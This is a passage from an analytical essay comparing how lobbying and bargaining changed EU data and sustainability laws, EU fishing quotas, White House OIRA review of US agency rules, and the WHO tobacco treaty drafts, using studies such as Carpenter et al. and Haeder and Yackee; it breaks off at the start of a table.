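This is compatible with business weakening many laws. A company that opposes a new rule may get exemptions that leave it better off than under the original proposal but still worse off than before the rule.

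Lobbying over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was extensive, but its effect is hard to measure. The LobbyPlag project compared lobbyists' papers with the amendments that members of the Parliament proposed. It found that some members had copied wording from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, and some from privacy groups.

*David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) reproduces the campaigners' classification of 2,179 amendments. Members from the Left, the Socialists and the Greens mostly proposed stronger privacy protection, while members from the other groups mostly proposed weaker protection. This pattern doesn't show that lobbying changed anyone's mind. Ruohonen notes that lobbyists at this stage tend to avoid members known to disagree with them. The classification covers amendments that members tabled, many of which never became law.

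The final decision-makers set a higher maximum fine than the Commission had proposed. The Commission proposed 2 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, the Parliament asked for 5 percent, and the final law allows 4 percent. Technology companies had argued that regulators should not use sanctions at all, so they lost on fines by any baseline, although they may have won on other points. They did better with a companion proposal on the privacy of electronic communications. Ruohonen reports that relentless lobbying had helped to stall it by 2019. The Commission dropped it in 2025.

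Ruohonen also compared the resources of organisations in the EU's lobbying register that had declared an interest in privacy. The average business organisation had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil society group, but business organisations had vastly more in total. They could therefore follow more laws at once and contact more of the people negotiating them, though such access doesn't always bring success.

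### The corporate sustainability laws

The Commission itself proposed weakening two corporate sustainability laws, and the Parliament and the Council weakened them further. One law requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The other requires due diligence, which means looking for and addressing environmental damage and human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. The due diligence law had taken two years to negotiate and was less than a year old when the Commission proposed revising it on 26 February 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026).

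The main dispute was over which companies the laws should cover. The table gives the general thresholds for EU companies.

| Stage | Reporting | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | At least two of: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets | 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover |
| Commission, February 2025 | 1,000 employees, plus €50 million turnover or €25 million in assets | No change |
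| Council, June 2025 | 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Parliament, November 2025 | 1,750 employees and €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Final law, February 2026 | 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |

The Commission had already proposed to exempt most companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from the reporting law. The Parliament and the Council then raised the turnover threshold to €450 million and removed the alternative test based on assets. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) confirms that a company must now exceed both the employee and turnover thresholds. The Commission had not proposed changing the size thresholds in the due diligence law, so the whole increase there came from the Parliament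 and the Council. The law firm Ropes & Gray, cited by ESG Dive, expects the new thresholds to remove 90 percent of companies from the reporting law and 70 percent from the due diligence law.

Companies also have more time. Governments originally had until July 2026 to write the due diligence rules into national law. A separate law moved that deadline to 2027, and the revision then moved it to July 2028, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

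The Council presented the revision as a way to make European companies more competitive. Its statement, in Sustainability Reports' *EU Council signs off simplification of sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* (2026), says the new rules reduce paperwork and limit the burden that large companies pass on to smaller ones. Those are real benefits, but the thresholds alone can't show whether they outweigh the loss of information and protection.

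If the talks had failed, the stricter 2024 law would have stayed in place, but a qualified majority of governments and a majority in the Parliament both wanted a laxer one. The new size test for EU companies in the due diligence law changes only two figures, so an edit-distance algorithm would score it as a very small change.

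## EU fishing quotas set above scientific advice

Fishing quotas are easier to compare than laws, because the scientists' advice, the Commission's proposal and the ministers' decision are mostly in tonnes. Ministers set around 200 catch limits a year, and for many years most of them were higher than scientists advised. Part of the gap was already in the Commission's proposals. The gap has since narrowed a lot.

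### From advice to quota

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on how much fishers can catch from each stock, a population of one species in one area. When it has enough data, it bases the advice on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch fishers can take year after year without depleting the stock. Otherwise, it gives a cautious estimate called precautionary advice.

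The Commission turns this advice into a proposed catch limit. It first consults councils of industry and environmental groups, and it negotiates with countries such as Norway over the stocks they share with the EU. The member states' fisheries ministers then set the limit by qualified majority, in October for the Baltic and in December for most other waters. The European Parliament has no formal role, so the ministers alone make the final decision.

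Each country gets a fixed percentage of each limit, based on its past catches. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) points out that a minister who wants more fish for the home fleet must either make a deal with another country or raise the limit for everyone who fishes that stock.

### The excess from 2001 to 2015

Carpenter and colleagues collected about 3,000 decisions from 2001 to 2015 and could compare roughly half of them with ICES advice. On average, ministers set limits 20 percent above the advice, which allowed an extra 471,490 tonnes of fish a year. The average excess fell from 33 percent in 2001 to 7 percent in 2015, but the share of limits set above the advice stayed at about 7 in 10.

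These averages count any limit below the advice as an excess of zero. Suppose ICES advises 1,000 tonnes for each of two stocks, and ministers allow 1,200 for one and 800 for the other. The total matches the advice, but this method gives an excess of 200 tonnes, or 10 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore higher than the net difference between limits and advice. Carpenter and colleagues chose the method because the advice is a maximum, and catching too little of one species doesn't necessarily help another recover. That seems right for measuring overfishing, but the average could never have been negative, even if ministers had set every limit below the advice.

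The averages also give more weight to bigger stocks. Six species, including blue whiting, mackerel and herring, made up about four-fifths of the excess. Limits for pollack were almost three times the advice but added less than 2,000 tonnes a year to the excess. A small quota for a collapsed stock barely affects the averages, even when ICES has advised no fishing.

The baseline is approximate because the areas ICES assesses don't always match the areas for which ministers set limits. Carpenter and colleagues asked the Commission how it converts between them, but it did not explain, so they divided the advice equally among the areas.

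### How much came from the Commission

Carpenter and colleagues compared the advice with the final limits, which doesn't show how much of the excess was already in the Commission's proposals. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Analysis of Fisheries Council agreement on fishing opportunities in the north-east Atlantic* (2020) covers both the proposals and the final limits for 2020. Of the 68 limits that the Commission proposed in October 2019, 32 exceeded the advice (47 percent), as did 51 of the 110 that ministers adopted (46 percent).

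The Commission's October proposal put 32 limits above the scientific advice and ministers set 51 above it, but these totals don't show how many limits ministers raised above the advice. The Commission had not yet published a figure for 42 of the 110 stocks, because talks with other countries were still going on, the advice was late, or it was still evaluating the advice. If all 42 of these limits ended up above the advice, then only 9 of the other 68 did, and ministers must have brought at least 23 excessive proposals down to within the advice. If none of the 42 did, ministers must have raised at least 19 proposals from within the advice to above it. Because 32 of the proposed limits already exceeded the advice, adopting the October proposal unchanged would not have ended overfishing, as Pew Charitable Trusts also concluded.

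Ministers weakened enforcement in at least one case. The Commission wanted to require monitoring at sea for access to a quota for accidentally caught fish. Ministers removed this requirement, although they also agreed extra protective measures for cod and whiting in the Celtic Sea.

### Why ministers go above the advice

Cutting a quota reduces jobs and income in the same year, while any benefit comes later and may go partly to other countries' fleets. Carpenter and colleagues put employment in EU sea fishing at about 145,000 people. They also cite John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, who said that the arguments are about conservation only when they concern somebody else's country.

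Ministers have a better argument for exceeding scientific advice in mixed fisheries, where one net catches several species. The EU *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) sets out their reasoning on cod in the Celtic Sea. ICES had advised a catch of zero for 2022, but ministers allowed 644 tonnes as by-catch (fish that boats catch while targeting other species). Boats in those waters catch cod along with haddock, whiting, sole and Norway lobster. Since 2019, EU law has generally required them to land all their catch of species with quotas and count it against those quotas. Cod is then called a "choke species" because boats have to stop fishing altogether when its quota runs out, and with a quota of zero they could not legally start.

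The ministers' lawyers added that a small quota rewards boats that learn to avoid cod, because those boats can keep fishing for longer. They also argued that some catches are necessary to collect data, and that following the advice strictly would hand the decision to scientists. ICES generally doesn't recommend a single answer for mixed fisheries, because the choice depends partly on whose losses matter more.

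These arguments depend on boats recording their by-catch. Commission audits found that many boats were still throwing fish overboard without recording them, and catches of three by-catch stocks exceeded even the raised limits in 2021. Carpenter and colleagues add that overshooting delays recovery, so the next year's advice again calls for cuts, and fishers may end up worse off. The choke problem is a good reason to set some by-catch quotas above zero, but it doesn't show how high they should be. It also explains little of the excess for mackerel, herring and blue whiting, which boats mostly target.

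### The record since 2020

The environmental law group ClientEarth found in *Taking stock 2024* (2024) that the share of limits set above scientific advice fell from 48 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2024. On average, limits went from 20 percent above advice to 3 percent below it. The 20 percent figure isn't directly comparable with Carpenter's 7 percent excess for 2015. ClientEarth averages the percentages for individual limits and lets low limits offset high ones, while Carpenter and colleagues weighted by tonnage.

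Some of the improvement may not be real. Ministers abolished a few limits, so those can no longer be counted as exceeding the advice. ICES now advises on total catches, including fish that boats used to throw back, so a limit equal to the advice still allows overfishing if crews discard fish illegally. ClientEarth's figures also leave out the Baltic, where ministers and the Commission have disagreed most openly.

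The Baltic is better than the Atlantic for comparing proposals with decisions, because the Commission publishes a figure for all ten stocks before ministers meet. *Sweden voted against excessive herring quotas* (Hamrén, 2025) gives most of the tonnages for 2026, and World Fishing's *2026 Baltic Sea fishing opportunities proposed* gives the by-catch cuts the Commission proposed. The 2027 proposals come from PortNews' *EU ministers open Baltic Sea quota talks*, and the outcomes come from 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r* and dpa-AFX's *Keine neuen Einschränkungen für Ostseefischer*. Some of the rounded figures in the table are calculated from percentage changes.

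| Stock (tonnes) | 2026 proposed | 2026 adopted | 2027 proposed | 2027 adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central herring | 83,800 | about 96,000 | 143,860 | about 165,000 |
| Bothnian herring | 25,500 | 39,100 at first | 57,308 | about 62,500 |
| Sprat | 139,500 | 201,975 | 291,590 | about 292,000 |
| Western herring, by-catch | about 390 | 788 | 437 | 788 |
| Eastern cod, by-catch | about 160 | 430 | 211 | 430 |
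| Western cod, by-catch | about 40 | 266 | 31 | 266 |

ICES advised zero catch for the three by-catch stocks, so all of the catch allowed was above the advice. For 2027, the Commission proposed limits totalling 679 tonnes and ministers set limits totalling 1,484, so a little under half of the excess was already in the proposal. The Commission gave the same reason that ministers give, the choke problem.

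The herring limits are harder to judge. For Bothnian herring in 2026, ministers set a limit 53 percent above the Commission's proposal but 30 percent below the lowest figure in ICES' main recommendation, which was 55,869 to 62,648 tonnes. The Danish minister who chaired the meeting presented this as restraint. Sara Söderström, a fisheries researcher whom Hamrén interviewed, said the limit breached the EU's Baltic plan. The plan requires limits that keep the chance of the stock falling below a critical level under 5 percent, and the ICES range carried a chance of 9 to 10 percent. ICES calculates its main recommendation according to the Commission's instructions, which had not included the 5 percent rule.

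For central herring, the legal argument depends on a smaller adjustment. Coalition Clean Baltic's *Fisheries Ministers Risk Breaking EU Law, Jeopardising Baltic Sea Recovery* (2025) cites an ICES estimate that a total catch of 103,073 tonnes would carry exactly the 5 percent risk. The ministers set a limit below that, but Russia also fishes this stock, and herring from the Gulf of Riga mix with it. Accounting for both, the environmental groups calculate that the EU's limit should have been under 89,827 tonnes.

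The Commission agreed with the critics, writing in a statement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2025) that the limits for Bothnian, central and western herring should all have met the 5 percent test. Estonia complained that ministers had ignored the ranges in the scientific advice, which for Bothnian herring means that they had set the limit below the range. The Commission also promised Finland that it would ask ICES to update the Bothnian advice with newer data. For 2027, it proposed a 3 percent increase to 57,308 tonnes, which implies that the 2026 limit had meanwhile risen to about 56,000 tonnes, more than twice the original proposal.

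Environmental groups asked ministers to follow the Commission's proposed 2027 limits for central herring, western herring and both cod stocks, in a request published by Seas At Risk, but ministers exceeded the proposal for all four. The fishing industry had more success. Europêche (2025), its EU association, welcomed the 2026 deal because it thought the Commission's proposal would have closed many companies. For 2027, Germany's minister fought successfully to keep an exemption that lets small boats target western herring. The Commission thinks the exemption may conflict with EU law, according to Fishnews' *ЕС определился с квотами на Балтике*. However, ministers with fishing towns at home may have wanted these results even without lobbying.

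Outside the Baltic, the results for 2026 were mixed. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025) reports that ministers set 81 percent of the limits for EU-managed Atlantic stocks at the maximum sustainable yield level, as the Commission had proposed. The EU, the United Kingdom and Norway agreed to cut the limit for cod around northern Britain by 44 percent, according to Baird Maritime's *Scotland secures £540m in 2026 fishing opportunities following negotiations with coastal states*. In the western Mediterranean, ministers renewed the previous year's limits against the Commission's proposal. ClientEarth's *Environmental organisations urge the Commission to oppose rollover of Mediterranean fishing limits* (2026) urges the Commission to challenge the decision legally.

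Ministers will decide on the Atlantic limits for 2027 on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Commission has proposed cuts of 35 percent for red seabream and 20 percent for hake in Iberian waters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*. For blue whiting and Atlantic herring, the EU and its neighbours have accepted the total catches ICES advised for 2027 but have not agreed how to divide them, according to Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили*. If each country sets its own quota, the quotas can add up to more than the accepted total.

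### What reduced the excess

A legal deadline, the most obvious explanation for why quotas moved closer to scientific advice, does not fit the timing well. A 2013 reform required fishing at the maximum sustainable yield rate by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest for all stocks. But most of the years in which Carpenter and colleagues saw the excess shrink came before the reform, and ministers exceeded the advice more often as the final deadline approached. Pew Charitable Trusts found that, among limits with advice based on maximum sustainable yield, 29 percent exceeded that advice for 2018, 32 percent for 2019 and 37 percent for 2020.

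The deadline also applies to fewer stocks than the words "all stocks" suggest. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case started by the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice fails to rule on compliance*, the court held that ministers may not approve overfishing of target stocks, but it did not extend this rule to by-catch. The judges relied partly on a recital about choke species to interpret the articles.

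The General Court went further in June 2025, when it dismissed ClientEarth's challenge to the 2022 limits. It ruled that ministers have the same discretion over a target stock, such as Celtic Sea cod, when boats also catch it as by-catch. ClientEarth's initial complaint did lead the Council to announce that it would halve two limits for undulate ray, because of errors in a table.

According to ClientEarth, catch limits in 2024 exceeded scientific advice for 9 percent of target stocks and 46 percent of by-catch stocks. One would expect this difference if the law constrained ministers, but the choke problem would produce a similar pattern without any deadline.

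Better stock assessments probably explain some of the improvement. ClientEarth found that 80 percent of the 2024 limits followed the advice where ICES had a full assessment, compared with 56 percent where limited data allowed only precautionary advice. Stocks with limited data fell from 41 percent of the sample in 2015 to 11 percent in 2024. With the 2015 mix of stocks, about 30 percent of the 2024 limits would have exceeded the advice at these rates, instead of roughly 23 percent. Most of the change must have come from ministers following each type of advice more often, since for most of the years up to 2019 they followed precautionary advice less than 20 percent of the time.

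Ministers can also follow the advice more easily when stocks are recovering, because they don't have to cut anyone's quota. Carpenter and colleagues found that countries facing larger advised cuts received quotas further above the advice, and that the size of the advised cut accounted for 56 percent of the variation between countries. In the north-east Atlantic, the share of assessed stocks that were overfished fell from about 67 percent in 2003–2008 to 20 percent in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), although the same document gives 31 percent for 2024. It reports no significant recovery in the Baltic, which may be why the disputes there are so bitter. Following the advice also helps stocks recover, so the effect runs in both directions.

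The post-Brexit trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom added a fallback for setting catch limits on their shared stocks. If the two sides have not agreed on limits by 20 December, each must set provisional ones at the level that ICES advises. Either side can therefore insist on that level, but the two can still agree to exceed it. They agreed on the 2022 limits on 21 December 2021, a day late, so the EU began the year with provisional limits. In March it replaced them with the agreed ones, some of which were above the advice.

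The fallback was probably not the main cause of the improvement, since shared stocks have not done especially well. Among fully assessed stocks in 2024, 94 percent of the EU-only limits followed the advice, compared with 73 percent of the shared ones. For shared stocks with precautionary advice, the share of limits that followed it was 39 percent in 2020 and 40 percent in 2024. The fallback may still have prevented worse outcomes. The United Kingdom has also pushed for some limits below the advice, notably for sandeels, which seabirds eat.

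### Closed negotiations

Researchers can measure fairly well how far quotas exceed scientific advice, but they usually can't tell which governments asked for the excess. Carpenter and colleagues had to infer this from which countries gained. Spain and Portugal received the largest excess in percentage terms, at 37 percent each, while Denmark and the United Kingdom received the most in tonnes. The researchers thought these countries had probably lobbied for higher limits. But when a stock's limit rises, every country with a share of it gets more quota, including any that argued against the increase.

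ClientEarth complained about the secrecy of the December talks to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. ClientEarth says the Ombudsman found maladministration in 2019 and recommended that the Council publish the documents as soon as governments receive them. In 2024 ClientEarth wrote that the Council had still not done so and had refused access to papers on shared stocks on the grounds that disclosure might harm future negotiations. Since 2021 the United Kingdom has included campaign groups in its delegation for plenary sessions with the EU, and several EU governments have copied it. The Council's draft minutes for October 2025 include the formal statements on the Baltic deal, but they record the decision in a single sentence and don't list what each government wanted for each stock.

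## White House review of US agency rules

OIRA, the regulatory unit in the US president's budget office, can change a rule that an agency then publishes as its own. This makes its role less visible than that of EU fisheries ministers, who raise quotas in their own names, so its reviews attract some of the same suspicion as EU trilogues. Political scientists have measured how much text changes during these reviews, but they know much less about whether the changes weaken the rules.

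### How a rule goes through review

OIRA reviews many important rules twice. An agency sends it a proposed rule, publishes the version that OIRA clears, and invites public comments, usually for at least 60 days. The agency then writes a final rule that responds to the comments and sends that to OIRA as well. Outside groups can ask to meet OIRA during either review, so they get another chance to argue their case after the comment period has closed.

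OIRA's guide tells visitors that officials will be in "listening mode" at meetings and won't answer questions about the draft or hand out copies. Visitors may therefore have to argue about a text they haven't seen. *Regulatory Planning and Review*, the White House order that governs the process, requires OIRA to invite the agency to these meetings and send it any documents from visitors within 10 working days.

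The order leaves the agency's legal authority intact, and the president settles any dispute that OIRA's head cannot. But Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, expect agencies to accept most of OIRA's suggested changes because the office can stall a rule indefinitely.

### Lobbying and changes to the text

Haeder and Yackee collected the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Outside groups lobbied OIRA on only 126 of them during the final review. Because of gaps in the records, the main analysis covers 1,515 rules, including 119 that were lobbied.

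For the lobbied rules, the study used a plagiarism detector called WCopyfind to compare the draft that the agency sent for final review with the published rule. The software scored the difference between the two versions from 0 to 100 percent, ignoring small changes in punctuation, formatting and order. Both versions date from after the comment period, so the score excludes changes that the agency made in response to public comments. The median rule changed by 11 percent. The average was higher, at 18 percent, because a few rules changed a great deal.

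Lobbyists choose their targets and may go after rules that OIRA was likely to rewrite anyway, in which case the lobbied rules aren't a representative sample. Haeder and Yackee therefore used a Heckman selection model. The first step uses all 1,515 rules to estimate how likely each one was to attract lobbying, given its economic importance, the length of the review, the department that wrote it and other features. The second step estimates how much the 119 lobbied rules changed, with a correction based on the first. Standard tests indicated that the correction wasn't needed, but they kept it because the theoretical case for it was strong.

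The table shows how much more the text changed with each additional group, firm or meeting. An estimate generally needs to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

| One additional | Extra change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Interest group lobbying OIRA | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Professional lobbying firm | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Meeting with only industry groups | 2.3 | 0.9 |
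| Meeting with only public-interest groups | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Twenty more groups would thus be associated with about 12 more points of change. Haeder and Yackee also conclude that rules change more when only business groups lobby, but not when only public-interest groups do.

The study provides evidence that unopposed industry lobbying is associated with larger changes, but it can't show that public-interest lobbying is less effective. The estimate for public-interest groups is more than twice as large as the one for industry, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero. Public-interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, as Haeder and Yackee later acknowledged in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*.

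The researchers had also expected OIRA to change rules more when all the lobbyists were of the same type, whether business or public-interest, but a direct test found no significant effect.

### Were the rules weaker?

Like the edit distances that researchers use for EU laws, the difference score doesn't show whether a rule became weaker. Haeder and Yackee read the changes and rated them as minor, moderate or major, and weighting the scores by importance gave similar results. But a major change can either weaken or strengthen a rule, and they left the direction of the changes to later research.

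They describe two rules in more detail. One, from the Food and Drug Administration, ended exemptions for drugs that used ozone-depleting substances. A drug-industry group asked OIRA to delay the rule for a common asthma drug, and the final version gave that drug another year. No public-interest group had lobbied OIRA on the rule. The extra year clearly diluted the rule, although it may have helped patients who relied on the drug.

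The other rule came from the Social Security Administration and would have limited the discretion of the judges who hear benefit cases. The judges' union was the main lobbyist. During the review, a mandatory programme that took scheduling away from the judges became a three-year pilot, and a minimum number of cases per year was removed. These changes made the rule less strict for the judges, but it is hard to say whether the public lost anything.

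The study also can't show that lobbying caused the changes, as Haeder and Yackee say. Its second step compares lobbied rules only with one another. A rule that affects many industries will attract more groups and also give OIRA and other departments more to object to. The selection model corrects for why a rule attracted any lobbying, but not for why one rule attracted 40 groups and another only one. Haeder and Yackee did adjust for the rule's length and economic importance, which helps, but a short rule with little economic importance can still be controversial.

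Haeder and Yackee cite an earlier check by Congress's auditors, which found that for 7 of 11 rules, at least some of the budget office's recommendations resembled what outside parties had asked for. The auditors did not conclude that lobbying was the reason.

The study may also miss some of OIRA's influence, because it covers only the last stage. Rules changed 3 or 4 points less in the final review for each earlier formal review by OIRA, possibly because OIRA had already got much of what it wanted.

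### Who goes to the meetings

The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that in the group's own 2011 count, 65 percent of the participants in OIRA meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public-interest groups. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but Haeder and Yackee found a similar imbalance in their later study of nearly 800 meetings on 315 rules, where industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of the attendance. The two projects aren't entirely independent, since Haeder and Yackee's 2015 study used the Center's classification of groups, after checking it.

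OIRA meets with anyone who asks, so the imbalance mostly reflects which groups request meetings. The Center attributes this to a lack of money and staff, and to the cost of taking part for groups based outside Washington. It also found that rules with meetings were 29 percent more likely to change than rules without them. That figure is weaker evidence of influence than the regression results, because important and controversial rules tend to have more meetings and more changes.

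### Partisan or moderator?

According to The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?*, Haeder and Yackee later found little support for two theories about what OIRA does for the president. One is that it acts as a partisan and mostly changes rules from agencies whose politics differ from the president's. The other is that it acts as a moderator and reins in agencies at both political extremes. Rules from liberal agencies changed the most under both Bush, a Republican, and Obama, a Democrat.

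This fits the view that OIRA weakens regulation whoever is president, but Haeder and Yackee say in *When US presidents push for regulatory reform* that their study isn't conclusive evidence of a deregulatory bias. Their caution seems right, because they again measured how much rules changed, not whether the changes made them weaker or stricter. The agencies they classify as liberal also include EPA, whose rules may attract more objections simply because they can impose large costs on industry.

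### Coal ash before and after review

Individual rules can show whether a change made a rule weaker or stronger. In December 2008 a storage pond at a power plant in Kingston, Tennessee, failed and released 5.4 million cubic yards of coal ash, which can contain arsenic, lead and other toxic metals. EPA sent OIRA a draft rule on coal ash in October 2009, published a different proposal in May 2010, and then released a copy with the edits marked.

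| | EPA's draft, October 2009 | Proposal, May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the ash | Hazardous waste | Either hazardous or non-hazardous waste |
| Who enforces the rule | The federal government | The federal government if hazardous, the states if not |
| Place of the non-hazardous option | A request for comments | A complete alternative regulation |

EPA wrote in its draft coal ash proposal that leaving the ash classified as non-hazardous "would not be protective of human health and the environment", according to The Rural Blog's *EPA coal ash proposal was weakened* (2010). The summary of the published proposal, EPA's *Hazardous and Solid Waste Management System* (2010), instead presents the hazardous and non-hazardous options as alternatives.

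The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, recorded its own and other departments' objections in *Interagency Working Comments on Draft Rule under EO 12866*. Their main worry was that a "hazardous" label would discourage companies from recycling the ash into products such as cement and wallboard. EPA had said in its draft that it was unconvinced stigma alone would drive people away. OMB replied that stigma does drive buyers away in the housing market, and asked EPA to support its view with academic studies. OMB also noted that state authorities had dealt with most of the proven cases of damage, and said EPA had never clearly explained why federal permits and enforcement were necessary.

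These are reasonable questions, although a comparison with house buyers isn't strong evidence about cement. The choice of reviewers is harder to defend, because they included the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned company whose pond had failed. It opposed the hazardous label.

OIRA's review of EPA's coal ash proposal took 200 days, although the executive order allows no more than 120 unless the agency asks for longer. OIRA and EPA held at least 43 meetings with outsiders during the review, 30 of them with industry, according to *White House Misadventures in Coal Ash Rule* (2010) by the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group. The group considered the revised proposal weaker but acknowledged that the marked-up copy doesn't show who made the edits. In *Eye on OIRA*, a commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, Steinzor and Goodwin blamed OIRA's economists for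 the changes. EPA said its head, Lisa Jackson, had decided after extensive discussions that both options deserved consideration.

In December 2014 EPA chose the non-hazardous option for coal ash. The review may not have decided the outcome, because EPA had four and a half years and a public consultation in which to change its mind. No federal rule had covered coal ash disposal before, so even the weaker option was stricter than the status quo.

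Changes made during review don't always make it into the final rule. In 2012 EPA wanted to tighten the annual limit on soot from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 12. The environmental news site Grist reported that OMB told EPA to propose a range of 12 to 13, and that an OMB employee edited the announcement directly. EPA published the range and described it as consistent with its independent scientists' advice. That December, it adopted a final limit of 12.

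### The case for review

An agency with a mandate to reduce pollution or accidents may pay too little attention to costs elsewhere. Under the White House order, agencies should consider alternatives, including not regulating, and choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, including benefits that are hard to price, unless the law requires otherwise. Other departments reviewing the draft can point out side effects the agency missed, such as reduced recycling in the coal ash case. If a stricter rule would have greater net benefits, the same principle favours strengthening the draft.

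This can't explain every change, though. In Haeder and Yackee's 2015 study, about 82 percent of all rules and 53 percent of lobbied rules fell below the threshold for a formal cost-benefit analysis. Reviewers of those rules relied on a less detailed assessment and on the president's priorities, which the order also directs them to consider.

The other argument for review is that officials should answer to an elected president. President Trump used this argument in *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025) to extend review to the independent commissions. It is a good argument for letting the president overrule an agency, but it works best when voters can see that he has done so. The public record on coal ash includes the objections and the edits, yet it doesn't show whether Jackson changed her mind or gave in.

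### Review since 2025

Trump's 2025 order covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy. In addition to White House review, the order lets the budget director restrict how independent agencies spend their money and bars their staff from advancing a legal interpretation that contradicts the president or the attorney general.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss commissioners at will, which made the order much easier to enforce. The president can now fire an agency head who refuses to submit a rule (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the accountability argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision lets presidents defy the laws they are supposed to carry out (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements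 Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission already works under the new system, and in August 2026 it sent OIRA three draft proposals, including one to repeal the federal rule on shareholder proposals. Its commissioners vote only after OIRA has finished, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026), so the White House can change a text before the commission formally considers it. In *Trump executive order puts independent agencies on a leash*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the extension of OIRA review to independent agencies, although it doesn't think OIRA scrutinises rules from the agencies it already reviewed very hard.

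OIRA now reviews deregulatory rules faster. A memo from October 2025 sets a normal maximum of 28 days for these rules, and 14 days for repeals of rules that the administration considers plainly unlawful, compared with 90 days for other rules. According to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*, the memo also urges agencies to skip public comment on some repeals. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) warns that outsiders will have fewer opportunities to take part, and that small businesses and tribal governments may suffer most. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes the administration as saying that slow procedures are costly and delay the president's agenda.

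In July 2026 the administration listed 702 planned deregulatory actions. It expects the repeals it completes by the end of September to save $1.5 trillion, mostly from withdrawing the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026). Liberal groups object that this estimate doesn't fully count the benefits of the rules. Comparing drafts before and after OIRA review would reveal little about such repeals, because a draft can pass unchanged when the agency and the White House both want to remove a rule.

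## The WHO tobacco treaty

Governments negotiated the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, by consensus. Any of them could hold up a clause it disliked, and nobody could end an argument the way the White House can over an American rule. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, adopted the treaty unanimously in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. It covers advertising, packaging, second-hand smoke, taxes, smuggling and sales to children. Several clauses came out weaker than in the early drafts, as the theory of consensus bargaining predicts, but others, including the one on advertising, came out stricter.

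### Who wrote the drafts

A working group open to all member states prepared the first material in 1999 and 2000. The chair of the talks, the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, turned it into a draft treaty in January 2001, and governments spent the next year adding alternatives to it. Amorim's successor, Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa, wrote a new draft, released in July 2002, and revised it in January 2003, before the sixth and last session. This history comes from Seixas Corrêa's own report (WHO 2003).

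The chairs wrote the drafts with input from governments. Twenty states and the European Community proposed wording for the July 2002 draft, according to WHO's *在2002年5月15日之前为主席新文本提交的文本提案和定义* (2002). The early drafts are therefore a less independent baseline than, say, scientific advice on fish stocks.

### Japan's proposals

In *Health treaty dilution* (2006), Assunta and Chapman traced Japan's part in the treaty talks. They reviewed 96 documents, including session summaries, speeches and proposed wording, and interviewed nine people, among them Japanese officials, campaigners and the former head of WHO's tobacco programme. Japan's Finance Ministry refused an interview and never sent the written answers it had promised.

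Japan's government had a large financial interest in the result. By law, it had to own 67 percent of Japan Tobacco, the world's third-largest multinational tobacco company, until March 2002, and it still held 50 percent when the study appeared. Japan's delegation grew from seven people at the first session to 20 at the last, more than any other country sent. By then it included as many representatives from the Finance Ministry as from the Health Ministry.

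Before the talks began, Japan Tobacco told a WHO hearing that governments should be free to choose their own rules, using the word "appropriate" eight times in five minutes. Over the six sessions, the Japanese government used the same word at least 34 times in its proposals and asked for deletions at least 35 times. The final treaty contains "appropriate" 62 times and "may" 27 times.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because Assunta and Chapman give no matching count for the early drafts. Amorim's draft, WHO's *Texto propuesto por el Presidente para un convenio marco* (2001), already called for "appropriate" measures in many places. It also limited several duties, including those on tobacco taxes, to what a country could do within its means and capabilities. Assunta and Chapman present that phrase as a Japanese proposal from November 2001, ten months after Amorim's draft,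 so Japan may have been defending existing wording.

### The clauses, draft by draft

The drafts themselves are better evidence. The final text here is the one that WHO (2003) published.

| Subject | January 2001 | July 2002 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
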